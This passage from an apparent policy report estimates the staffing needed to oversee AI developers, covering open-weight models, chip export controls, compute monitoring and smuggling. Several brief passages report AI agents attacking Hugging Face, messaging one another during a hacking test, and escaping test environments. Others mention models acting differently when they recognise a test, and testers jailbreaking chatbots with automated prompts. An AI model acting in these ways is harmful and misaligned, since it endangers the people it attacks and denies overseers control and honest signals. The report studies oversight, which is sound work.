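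Platform duties have the same weakness. If Hugging Face removed a model, people could get it from ModelScope or pass copies to each other, as they did with LLaMA. One reason customers choose open models is to avoid sending confidential data to a company that keeps it, and monitoring by hosts would take that benefit away. Hospitals and law firms might object more strongly than people who want to hide what they are doing, since those people could move to a host in another country or run the model privately.

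### Punishing misuse and preparing for it

Much harmful use of AI is already illegal, and many deployers already have a regulator. A bank that used V4 Pro to decide on loans would have to satisfy its supervisors, whoever developed the model. A company that sold it as part of a medical device would have to deal with the FDA. These agencies know their industries and have inspectors, so governments would not have to build a new body to watch every deployer. But they need people who understand AI, and dozens of agencies would compete for those people with one another and with the developers.

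Criminal law covers users who have no regulator, but enforcing it depends on finding them, and open weights make that harder. Even Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. An attacker running an open model privately would have left records only on their own machines, and might live in a country that would not extradite them. Prosecution also comes after the damage, which may be acceptable for fraud but not for a biological weapon.

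The last reply is to assume that dangerous capabilities will spread and to invest in resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. That includes keeping software up to date, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and giving defenders AI tools at least as good as the attackers'. Open models can help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

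Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates this. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. That seems the most serious weakness of the resilience approach, which depends on thousands of organisations improving their security, including many that have neglected it for decades. A safeguard in a closed model, by contrast, protects all of them at once for as long as it works. Resilience is also hard to monitor, because no regulator has enough inspectors to check every hospital's software.

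### Koonin's case for regulating uses instead

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders, for example in lending or medical diagnosis, and are already doing so. He thinks they cannot control the development of ever more capable models, because hundreds of institutions in dozens of countries pursue it with published methods.

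He gives three reasons. First, inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. Second, countries abandon agreements that put them at a military or economic disadvantage, and democracies would comply more honestly than their rivals. Third, AI brings so many benefits, from cancer diagnosis to crop yields, that voters would not support restraint for long.

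Koonin also objects to the comparison with banks. A bank cannot escape supervision because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. He argues that an AI company that found supervision intolerable "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". Any comparison of AI developers with banks should account for this difference in dependence. But a company that earns billions from American customers would find it expensive to leave, and the EU already applies its rules to foreign companies that sell there. Publishing the weights would not free a company from the FRONTIER Act either, because the Act's duties begin with training.

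He would still require developers in the United States to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, and he sees "genuine merit" in examiners who stay in continuous contact with a company and can demand changes. He disagrees with those who expect such supervision to control AI worldwide. Supporters of close oversight could accept most of this and still want the dedicated teams.

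His claim that applications are easier to regulate holds for employers, hospitals and banks, which have addresses and often licences. It is much less convincing for private users. Someone who runs V4 Pro on rented servers to attack a hospital is a user, not a developer, and is harder for officials to find than any frontier developer.

Koonin also overstates how easily anyone can train a capable model. "A credit card and a cloud account will suffice", he writes. That is true of fine-tuning an open-weight model, as the $900 example suggests, but training a new frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. He treats that computing power as something anyone can buy, though the United States has spent years trying to keep the best chips from Chinese developers.

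## Chip export controls: watching computing power instead of developers

If cheaper training produces more developers than a regulator can supervise, officials could watch the supply of computing power instead. Training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few firms make those chips or the machines that produce them. A stage of supply that so few firms control is called a compute chokepoint. The United States has used several chokepoints since 2022 to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers. Its record is the best evidence of how well officials can track chips and how many officials that takes.

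### From lithography machine to data centre

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips, working from designs by Nvidia and a few other companies. Other firms build the chips into servers, and cloud providers or large developers install the servers in data centres.

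| Stage | Number of firms or sites | What officials could learn there |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | One: ASML | Who will be able to build leading chip factories |
| Leading chip factories | Two: TSMC, with about 90% of the market in 2020, and Samsung | How many advanced chips exist, and who ordered them |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, with over 90% of data-centre graphics chips in the early 2020s; also AMD, Google and Amazon | Who buys the chips |
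| Large cloud providers | Three outside China: Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Who rents chips, how many and for how long |
| Data centres | About 140 above 100 megawatts in 2023 | Where the chips are and how much power they draw |

Most of these counts come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024), and some are out of date. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's own AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, so Nvidia now has a serious competitor. The AI chip supply chain is still more concentrated than the supply chain for nuclear technology, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Each item that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

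Sastry and colleagues give three other reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Officials can detect it, because 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and a site that size needs a large building and permits. Its owner can cut off a customer's access, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. Officials can also count it, because each type of chip has a known speed. But officials who find a data centre still don't know which models run inside, and a company or government could hide one underground or in another industrial building.

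### How many sites could train a frontier model

The length of a training run depends on its training compute (C), the number of chips (n), the operations each chip can do per second (r), and the share of that speed the run achieves in practice (u):

days = C / (n × r × u × 86,400)

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the numerical precision developers often use for training. At 40% of that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days.

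| H100 chips | Days for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 3,858 (over ten years) | 1 megawatt |
| 20,000 | 145 | 26 megawatts |
| 32,000 | 90 | 41 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 | 128 megawatts |

Chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation are a little over twice as fast, so about 14,000 of them could finish in 90 days.

The 140 large data centres of 2023 all had enough electricity for a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, though most were full of ordinary servers. The number of chips sets an upper limit on how many sites could do such a run. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts chip sales from 2022 to 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its speed relative to an H100. That is enough for 625 clusters of 32,000. Because some chips are scattered in small groups, the number of capable sites is probably in the low hundreds, and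 it is rising. Placing two resident inspectors at each of 140 sites would take 280 people.

Far fewer sites can train the largest models. Training Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require about 148,000 H100s for 90 days. Belfield thinks a record training run in 2030 could need 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. So, as with compute thresholds, the list of sites stays short only if the regulator updates its criteria as the largest training runs grow.

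### The agency that polices chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods and investigates illegal exports. Even before it added new rules in November 2026, exporters needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

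The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications for all kinds of goods in 2025, taking an average of 62 days each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* reports that the licensing division has 218 employees, or about 140 applications per employee. They also have other duties, so they can spend little more than a day on each application on average.

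The enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million in fiscal year 2026, according to *FY27 BIS Budget*, the agency head's testimony to Congress (Kessler, 2026). It stationed 25 officials overseas. In fiscal year 2025, BIS made 1,840 checks on buyers in 73 countries, and officers abroad did about 88% of them. If there were 25 officers then too, each did about 65. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before the goods left the United States, so BIS usually looked for diversion after it could have happened. The unit also investigates many exports besides chips. In fiscal year 2025, it helped convict people who sent firearms to Mexico and aircraft parts to Venezuela.

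Kessler told Congress that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and asked for 669 positions, 65 of them overseas, and $301 million. The figures support him, though any agency head has an incentive to ask for more at a budget hearing. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the entire BIS budget for 2026 at $235 million, about a third of what the NRC budgeted for 95 reactors. BIS has also done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, according to *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

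### Chips that reached China anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so the lower end is fairly well documented, but the upper end depends on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

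Smuggled chips would be only about 3% of the 20 million sold worldwide. A regulator that only wanted to know where most computing power was could tolerate losing track of 3%, but the US government wanted to keep these chips out of one country, and by that standard the controls performed badly. A single owner with 660,000 H100s in one place could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in under five days, although the smuggled chips presumably have many owners.

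In the largest smuggling case so far, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. They allegedly used fake documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. No court has convicted them, but if the accusation is true, inspectors who only count servers can miss a large diversion and need to see the chips running.

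Published weights can expose some evasion, but only after training has finished. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest, but do not prove, that the models' developers used banned Blackwell chips.

Export controls test compute monitoring under difficult conditions. Smugglers work abroad, where American officials have few powers, and earn a large profit on each chip. An American developer that rents chips from an American cloud provider has less reason to hide and would find hiding harder, because a court could order the provider to hand over its records.

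### The rules in December 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. BIS began reviewing such sales case by case in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold for use in the United States, an outside laboratory had to test the chips in the United States, and chips imported into the country for this purpose faced a 25% tariff. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipments in November without saying why.

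The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, more licensing officers might not have made the reviews stricter. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors also learned that senior officials' views could matter as much as the supervisors' own findings.

Chinese companies could still rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will give companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies headquartered in other countries that are under American arms embargoes. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets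 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule makes exporters do much of the checking. They are expected to keep records of how the data centre establishes who owns its customers (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). If the data centre refuses to give this information, officials will presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, and to chips already installed if their use changes. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence.

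The rule's limit is well below the American thresholds for frontier developers. A cluster of 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could match the estimated training compute of DeepSeek V4 Pro in about a year. However, the records the rule creates concern who owns the customers, and it imposes no comparable check on what an American or European customer does with rented chips.

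The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-headquartered companies that report monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a narrower exemption. These requirements will bring more applications and reports to an agency that was already short of staff.

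Congress may soon add more export controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December, leaders cleared three bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which neither chamber had yet passed in final form. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment such as ASML's. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad, and chipmakers would have to tell the government if they suspected a diversion (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

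Concentration also gives the firms at a chokepoint political influence. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort that got an earlier chip bill removed from the defence package. As with Boeing, officials have only one company to deal with, but it can put a great deal of effort into lobbying them.

### Location checks, registries and usage reports

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among methods that include inspections, statements by the company, and signals from the chip itself. To check a chip's location by signal, a server at a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A cryptographic key inside the chip would make it hard for a smuggler to have another machine reply in its place. The timing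 could show that a chip sold to Singapore is not in Shenzhen, but it would not identify who is using the chip over the internet.

The chip industry's trade association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's later actions support his account. On 30 November it announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits.

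Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version passed by a House committee allows "periodic" audits, which would give owners time to move chips before an inspector arrived. The Super Micro case makes this worry reasonable. The committee's version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement.

Other proposals would monitor how companies use chips domestically. President Biden's 2023 executive order told companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at that limit could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about a month. A cluster of 32,000 H100s would have fallen below the limit but could finish the same run in three months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

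Belfield describes how such a regime could grow. At first, developers would notify the government before a frontier training run. Later, they would submit a risk assessment or even wait for approval. They would also have to protect their models better against theft. Data centres would send auditors anonymised reports on how customers used their chips, and regulators might eventually use test results to decide whether a model could be released. A company that refused to take part could not accumulate enough chips for a frontier run.

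An auditor could check the usage reports by sending mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. An idle chip can solve its challenge in time, so one that misses the deadline may be busy with an undeclared training run. But auditors would learn only whether a chip is in use, and most large data centres keep their chips busy serving customers, so they would still have to find out what the busy chips were doing.

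Belfield would add an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to align national rules, monitor compliance and inspect data centres. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow only countries with a certified regulatory regime to import advanced chips. It would begin with a unique number for every chip and a registry of owners, followed by random audits and security features built into the chips. He expects this to take years or decades. The United States has not used its chip exports this way. Its published conditions for H200 sales cover quantity, testing and tariffs, and do not require China to regulate its developers.

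| Measure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Export licences for advanced chips | In law |
| Customer checks by data centres abroad | In law since November, enforced through chip suppliers and aimed mainly at Chinese customers |
| Reports of large training runs and clusters at home | Ordered in 2023, revoked in 2025 |
| Tracking of exported chips | Early commercial software; a legal duty awaits the defence bill |
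| Registry of chips | Malaysia has announced that data centres must disclose chip imports and power use; an international registry exists only on paper |
| Challenges to detect undeclared training | On paper |
| International agency and chip agreement | On paper |

### What chip records would miss

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If the compute required for a given capability halves every year, a run that takes 90 days on 32,000 H100s would need only 4,000 to finish in the same time three years later. Those 4,000 chips need about 5 megawatts, which very many buildings can supply.

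A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. With 6,400 H100s at each of five sites, no site would draw much more than 8 megawatts. Satellite images might not reveal the run, but if one cloud provider ran all five sites, its bills would still show one customer renting all the chips. A developer that rented from five providers would go unnoticed unless somebody combined the providers' reports. Belfield concedes that advances in training across multiple sites would make his proposals much less compelling.

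Most AI computing runs existing models rather than training new ones. Amazon's cloud business once estimated that running models made up 90% of its AI workload, according to Sastry and colleagues. A busy data centre is therefore weak evidence that a new model is being trained. If models improve by reasoning longer, as Caputo argues, some of the gain in capability will come from computing that looks like ordinary use.

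The committee's version of the Chip Security Act also leaves a gap for chips already abroad. It covers chips that a company exports or transfers after the requirement begins, so a chip that stayed where it was would escape tracking. This gap should shrink, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Within a few years, untracked chips would make up a small part of total computing power.

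Analysts disagree about how soon China could do without American chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that Huawei would produce only about 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of AI chip components a year if they used all their advanced capacity for them. These estimates measure different things, since a chip also needs scarce memory and Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's. Even the low estimate is a problem for a monitoring regime, because a 90-day run at 10²⁶ FLOP takes less than 0.2% of the chips sold through 2025. A few percent of Nvidia's output is therefore enough for many such runs, and American officials would have no records of them.

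Fine-tuning like the $900 job described earlier is far too small for any of these methods to detect.

### What officials would still have to ask the developer

Compute records would be most useful for deciding whom to supervise. If cloud providers and chip sellers reported their largest customers, a regulator could notice an unfamiliar company with 30,000 chips months before it released a model. If a developer claimed to have used slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the regulator could also check whether it had rented far more computing power than it would have needed. Epoch's estimates from benchmark scores are too rough for that check.

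Few firms would have to supply the records. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Microsoft design most of the chips or run the largest clouds, and at 20 officials per firm, a regulator would need 100 people to monitor them. It might well need fewer, because comparing bills and shipping records is easier than judging a safety case. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop AI models, and the large cloud companies have partnerships with most of the other leading developers. The regulator would therefore have to check the cloud companies' reports against Nvidia's sales or the electricity the companies used.

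Tracking computing power would not tell officials what data a developer used, what its model can do, or whether its safeguards work. When OpenAI's agents passed messages to one another during a hacking test in July 2026, compute records would have shown only that the company was running many chips, as it did every day. To learn about the messages, officials would have needed the agents' transcripts or someone at OpenAI who had read them.

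## What the cases show about staffing

A regulator can use compute records to identify which companies to oversee, but it still needs staff to oversee them. The number needed varies greatly by industry.

| Body | Firms or sites it follows most closely | Staff or hours for each | Who pays | Continuous or periodic | What happens to the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, nuclear plants | 54 sites | Two resident inspectors; 1,245 baseline hours a year | Plant owners | Continuous, plus visits by specialists | Users of radioactive materials get a visit every one to five years, mostly from states |
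| New York Fed, largest financial companies (2014) | 12 | About 20 people | The Fed, partly offset by charges on large banks | Continuous | Small banks share a pool of examiners |
| FAA, large passenger jets | One manufacturer | 45 people for delegated work (2019); 34 for production (2023) | Taxpayers and air travellers; Boeing pays its delegates | Continuous | Smaller aviation companies share local inspectors |
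| FDA, medicines | None; thousands of companies | Reviewers for each product | Fees cover about half the agency's budget | Periodic | Some foreign factories wait many years for an inspection |
| EU AI Office | About 10 | At most 3.8 safety staff | EU budget | Written requests so far | Lighter duties; complaints and expert alerts |
| Embedded AI evaluators | Two developers | Teams of six | Donors and developers | From six weeks to open-ended | Nothing unless the developer invites them |
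| BIS, export licences | None; 30,500 applications a year | Little more than a day per application | Taxpayers | Periodic | Most buyers get no check |
| NTSB, accidents | None; about 1,200 aviation accidents a year | About 400 staff in total | Taxpayers | After an accident | One investigator, working mostly from documents |

None of these bodies keeps permanent staff at more than 54 places. Where an industry has more firms than that, regulators sort them into tiers and visit the lower tiers only occasionally, or review only their products. But this limit isn't fixed. The US Department of Agriculture sends inspectors to thousands of meat and poultry plants every working day, because the law requires it and the department can train ordinary recruits to do the job.

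Most of the regulators also delegate some of their monitoring. States inspect hospitals for the NRC, drug companies run their own trials, and chip exporters check their customers. Regulators then use estimates of risk to decide where to spend their remaining time, and several have made mistakes in doing so. Silicon Valley Bank grew fastest while it was in a lower supervisory tier, and the FAA may not know which tour operators use looser safety rules.

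The team sizes in the table apply only roughly to AI. Two inspectors can do a lot at a nuclear plant because reactors, unlike frontier developers, stay in one place, change slowly and have agreed measures of risk.

### An estimate for 5 to 300 developers

With figures from these cases, one can put numbers into the workload formula:

staff = F + (N × a) + (M × b) + (I × c)

| Term | Meaning | Assumption |
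|---|---|---|
| F | Fixed core, for standards, research and test tools | 70 people |
| N × a | Developers × team size | 17.5 people for each developer |
| M × b | Model reviews × staff-years per review | Four reviews a year for each developer, at 0.55 staff-years each |
| I × c | Incident reports × staff-years per report | 80 reports a year from each developer, at 0.033 staff-years each |

The figure for the fixed core comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that estimated what the US government's AI testing centre would need. IFP put the cost of developing evaluations and standards at $24.6 million a year, and the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000. That works out to about 70 people, close to the 60 assumed in the earlier estimate of user fees.

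A team of 17.5 people is midway between the 20 for each of the largest companies the New York Fed supervises and the 15 for Silicon Valley Bank. A review takes six people 20 working days, which is often the minimum time under evaluators' own standard. The incident figures are the same ones used to calculate 13 investigators for five developers.

| | 5 developers | 20 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
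| Fixed core | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Dedicated teams | 88 | 350 | 1,750 | 5,250 |
| Model reviews | 11 | 44 | 218 | 655 |
| Incidents | 13 | 52 | 262 | 785 |
| Total | 182 | 516 | 2,300 | 6,760 |

The NRC employed 2,477 people in total in June 2026. Overseeing 100 developers this closely would take nearly that many people, and overseeing 300 would take 2.7 times the NRC's workforce.

Team size affects staffing almost as much as the number of developers does. With teams of six, like METR's at Anthropic, a regulator would need 1,150 staff to monitor 100 developers and 3,310 to monitor 300. With teams of 45, the size of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's delegates, it would need 1,066 staff to monitor even 20 developers.

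Tiers would save the most staff. If ten of the 300 developers had full teams and one official followed each of the other 290, the teams would shrink from 5,250 people to 465, and the total would fall to 1,975. Nearly three-quarters of them would review models or investigate incidents. That share is probably an overestimate, because smaller developers would release fewer models and report fewer incidents. Still, to save staff on smaller developers, a regulator would also have to decide which of their models and incidents to ignore.

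### Is money or expertise scarcer?

At $350,000 a person, the largest case would cost about $2.4 billion a year. The proposal for a common evaluation fund implies that the leading AI companies each spent between $20 billion and $100 billion in capital on general-purpose AI in 2025. If five companies had each spent $20 billion, 2.4% of their combined spending could have paid for the oversight of all 300 developers.

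Higher salaries would make little difference. If every employee earned $1 million and the full cost of each was 1.8 times the salary, the ratio in IFP's estimate, the regulator for 300 developers would cost about $12 billion a year. The regulator for five developers would cost about $330 million, or about 0.33% of the same $100 billion.

A regulator can still be short of money if a legislature funds it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At IFP's cost per person, that would pay for fewer than 30 people. By May the centre had testing agreements with five developers, which Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) lists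 as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements are voluntary, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the centre's parent agency.

Almost everyone involved thinks the centre needs more money. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. Jay Obernolte, who also introduced the FRONTIER Act, sponsored a bill that would provide $20 million a year, but he thinks the centre needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee, then withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million to do everything the Trump administration has asked of it. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850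 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. That is slightly more than the $805 million that overseeing 100 developers would cost.

More money would not fix the centre's leadership problems. It lost a director within days of hiring him in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In October the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that the centre's findings could be softened to suit the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring it more funding. If all three leave, an office that can afford fewer than 30 people will lose more than a tenth of its staff.

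Britain has had more success. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million (about $88 million) a year, which exceeds the $64 million that overseeing five developers would cost. (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives roughly 100 employees, but seems to count only technical staff, since the institute had about 250 people in 2025.) The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October. But the institute has no regulatory power. The Star says its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, although the institute claims "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

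It also has trouble recruiting. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000, or about $195,000, and many have turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The highest package in a 2025 advertisement, copied on IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness London, UK*, consists of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance for technical talent. The post also requires a security clearance, which is open only to people who have lived in the UK for at least two years, and applicants must be willing to undergo a more thorough check called Developed Vetting.

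Conflict-of-interest rules can cost a recruit even more than the lower salary. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it seemed it might soon be worth $900 billion. At those valuations, a $100,000 stake would grow to about $22 million, before dilution by new investors. A regulator can hardly compensate people for giving up a gain that large, and it can't let them supervise a company they partly own.

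Both governments try to attract people for a few years of public service. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the American centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". This makes sense for an institute that tests models but suits dedicated teams less well, because an official who stays for two years may leave just as they have come to know the company.

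Expertise therefore seems to be the tighter limit for any regulator that can charge the industry. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to Hatheway, and universities and governments share the rest. Not every official needs an AI PhD, since a team also needs people who understand management and internal controls. But the best-funded government institute has taken three years to recruit a little over 100 technical staff. Staffing a regulator for five developers would be feasible. A regulator for 20 developers would need 516 people, which might be feasible after several years, and one for 60 would need about 1,400. For the rest of this decade, the practical limit for full teams is probably nearer 20 developers than 60.

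### What could make each firm cheaper to oversee

Banks file their accounts on standard quarterly forms, which helps officials compare thousands of small banks without a team at each. AI developers could similarly report how often an agent escaped its test environment, or how long they took to fix a problem after finding it, though forms work best once people agree on what to count.

Some monitoring could be automatic. For example, a developer's systems could notify officials whenever an agent gained administrator-level control of a computer. In June, one of OpenAI's tools raised an alert about the company's hacking test, and the staff on call let the test continue. If each developer's systems sent 20 alerts a day and an official spent ten minutes on each, the work would take less than one full-time employee per developer. Officials would mainly need the confidence to question a developer's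 explanation of an alert.

Testing is already partly automatic. The Star reports that the British institute's testers asked a chatbot for instructions on making anthrax and, when it refused, used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. The testers also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But IFP notes that evaluators still have to search hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was flawed. IFP also expects finished tests to go many years without major updates. That seems optimistic, because models keep improving and the British institute is already studying whether they behave differently when they recognise a test.

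AI tools could read much of this material. If a team spends half its time reading and these tools cut that time by four-fifths, the team would shrink from 17.5 people to 10.5, and the total for 100 developers would fall from 2,300 to 1,600.

In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the three investigators' 18 days of work would cost about $29,000 at IFP's rate, while the computing for their AI tools was worth about $400,000. Automation can replace scarce experts with computing, which the industry can afford, but experts still had to check the tools' important findings.

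Governments could also share the work. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to the British and American ones. With the EU's office, that makes ten public bodies. If all ten reviewed the same five developers' models, they would use about 110 staff-years on work that one could do in 11. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the British institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards for discussion, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*.

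But each country would save only 11 of its 182 staff by accepting another's reviews. It would save up to 88 more by also relying on another country's dedicated teams, as bank regulators often rely on the supervisor in a bank's home country. Since most frontier developers are American, other governments would have to trust an American supervisor. None exists, and the nearest equivalent, CAISSI, has stopped publishing its results.

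### What could make each firm more expensive

The estimate assumes four model reviews a year for each developer. If each developer released a new model every month, and officials also reviewed an equal number of models used only internally, they would do 24 reviews a year for each developer. This would take 13 people per developer, almost as many as the dedicated team.

Internal models are becoming harder to leave out. In a November letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer". It also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If the institute is right, a reviewer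 cannot simply check that a developer has used the usual techniques, so each review will take longer and the fixed core will need more researchers.

Incidents could grow fastest of all. Britain's 2026 budget gives £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If that money had to last four years, it would pay for a staff of about 38 at IFP's rate, nearly three times the 13 investigators assumed for five developers. However, the unit will also have to respond to incidents while they are happening.

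With ten times as many incidents as well as 24 reviews per developer, the regulator for five developers would need about 354 people instead of 182, nearly twice the staff for the same number of companies.

Even these figures leave out most of what agents do on an ordinary day. If the records of the 1,200 or so agents in OpenAI's hacking test were only a million words each, one person reading 250 words a minute for seven hours a day would need about 52 working years to read them, and a team of 17.5 people would need about three years.
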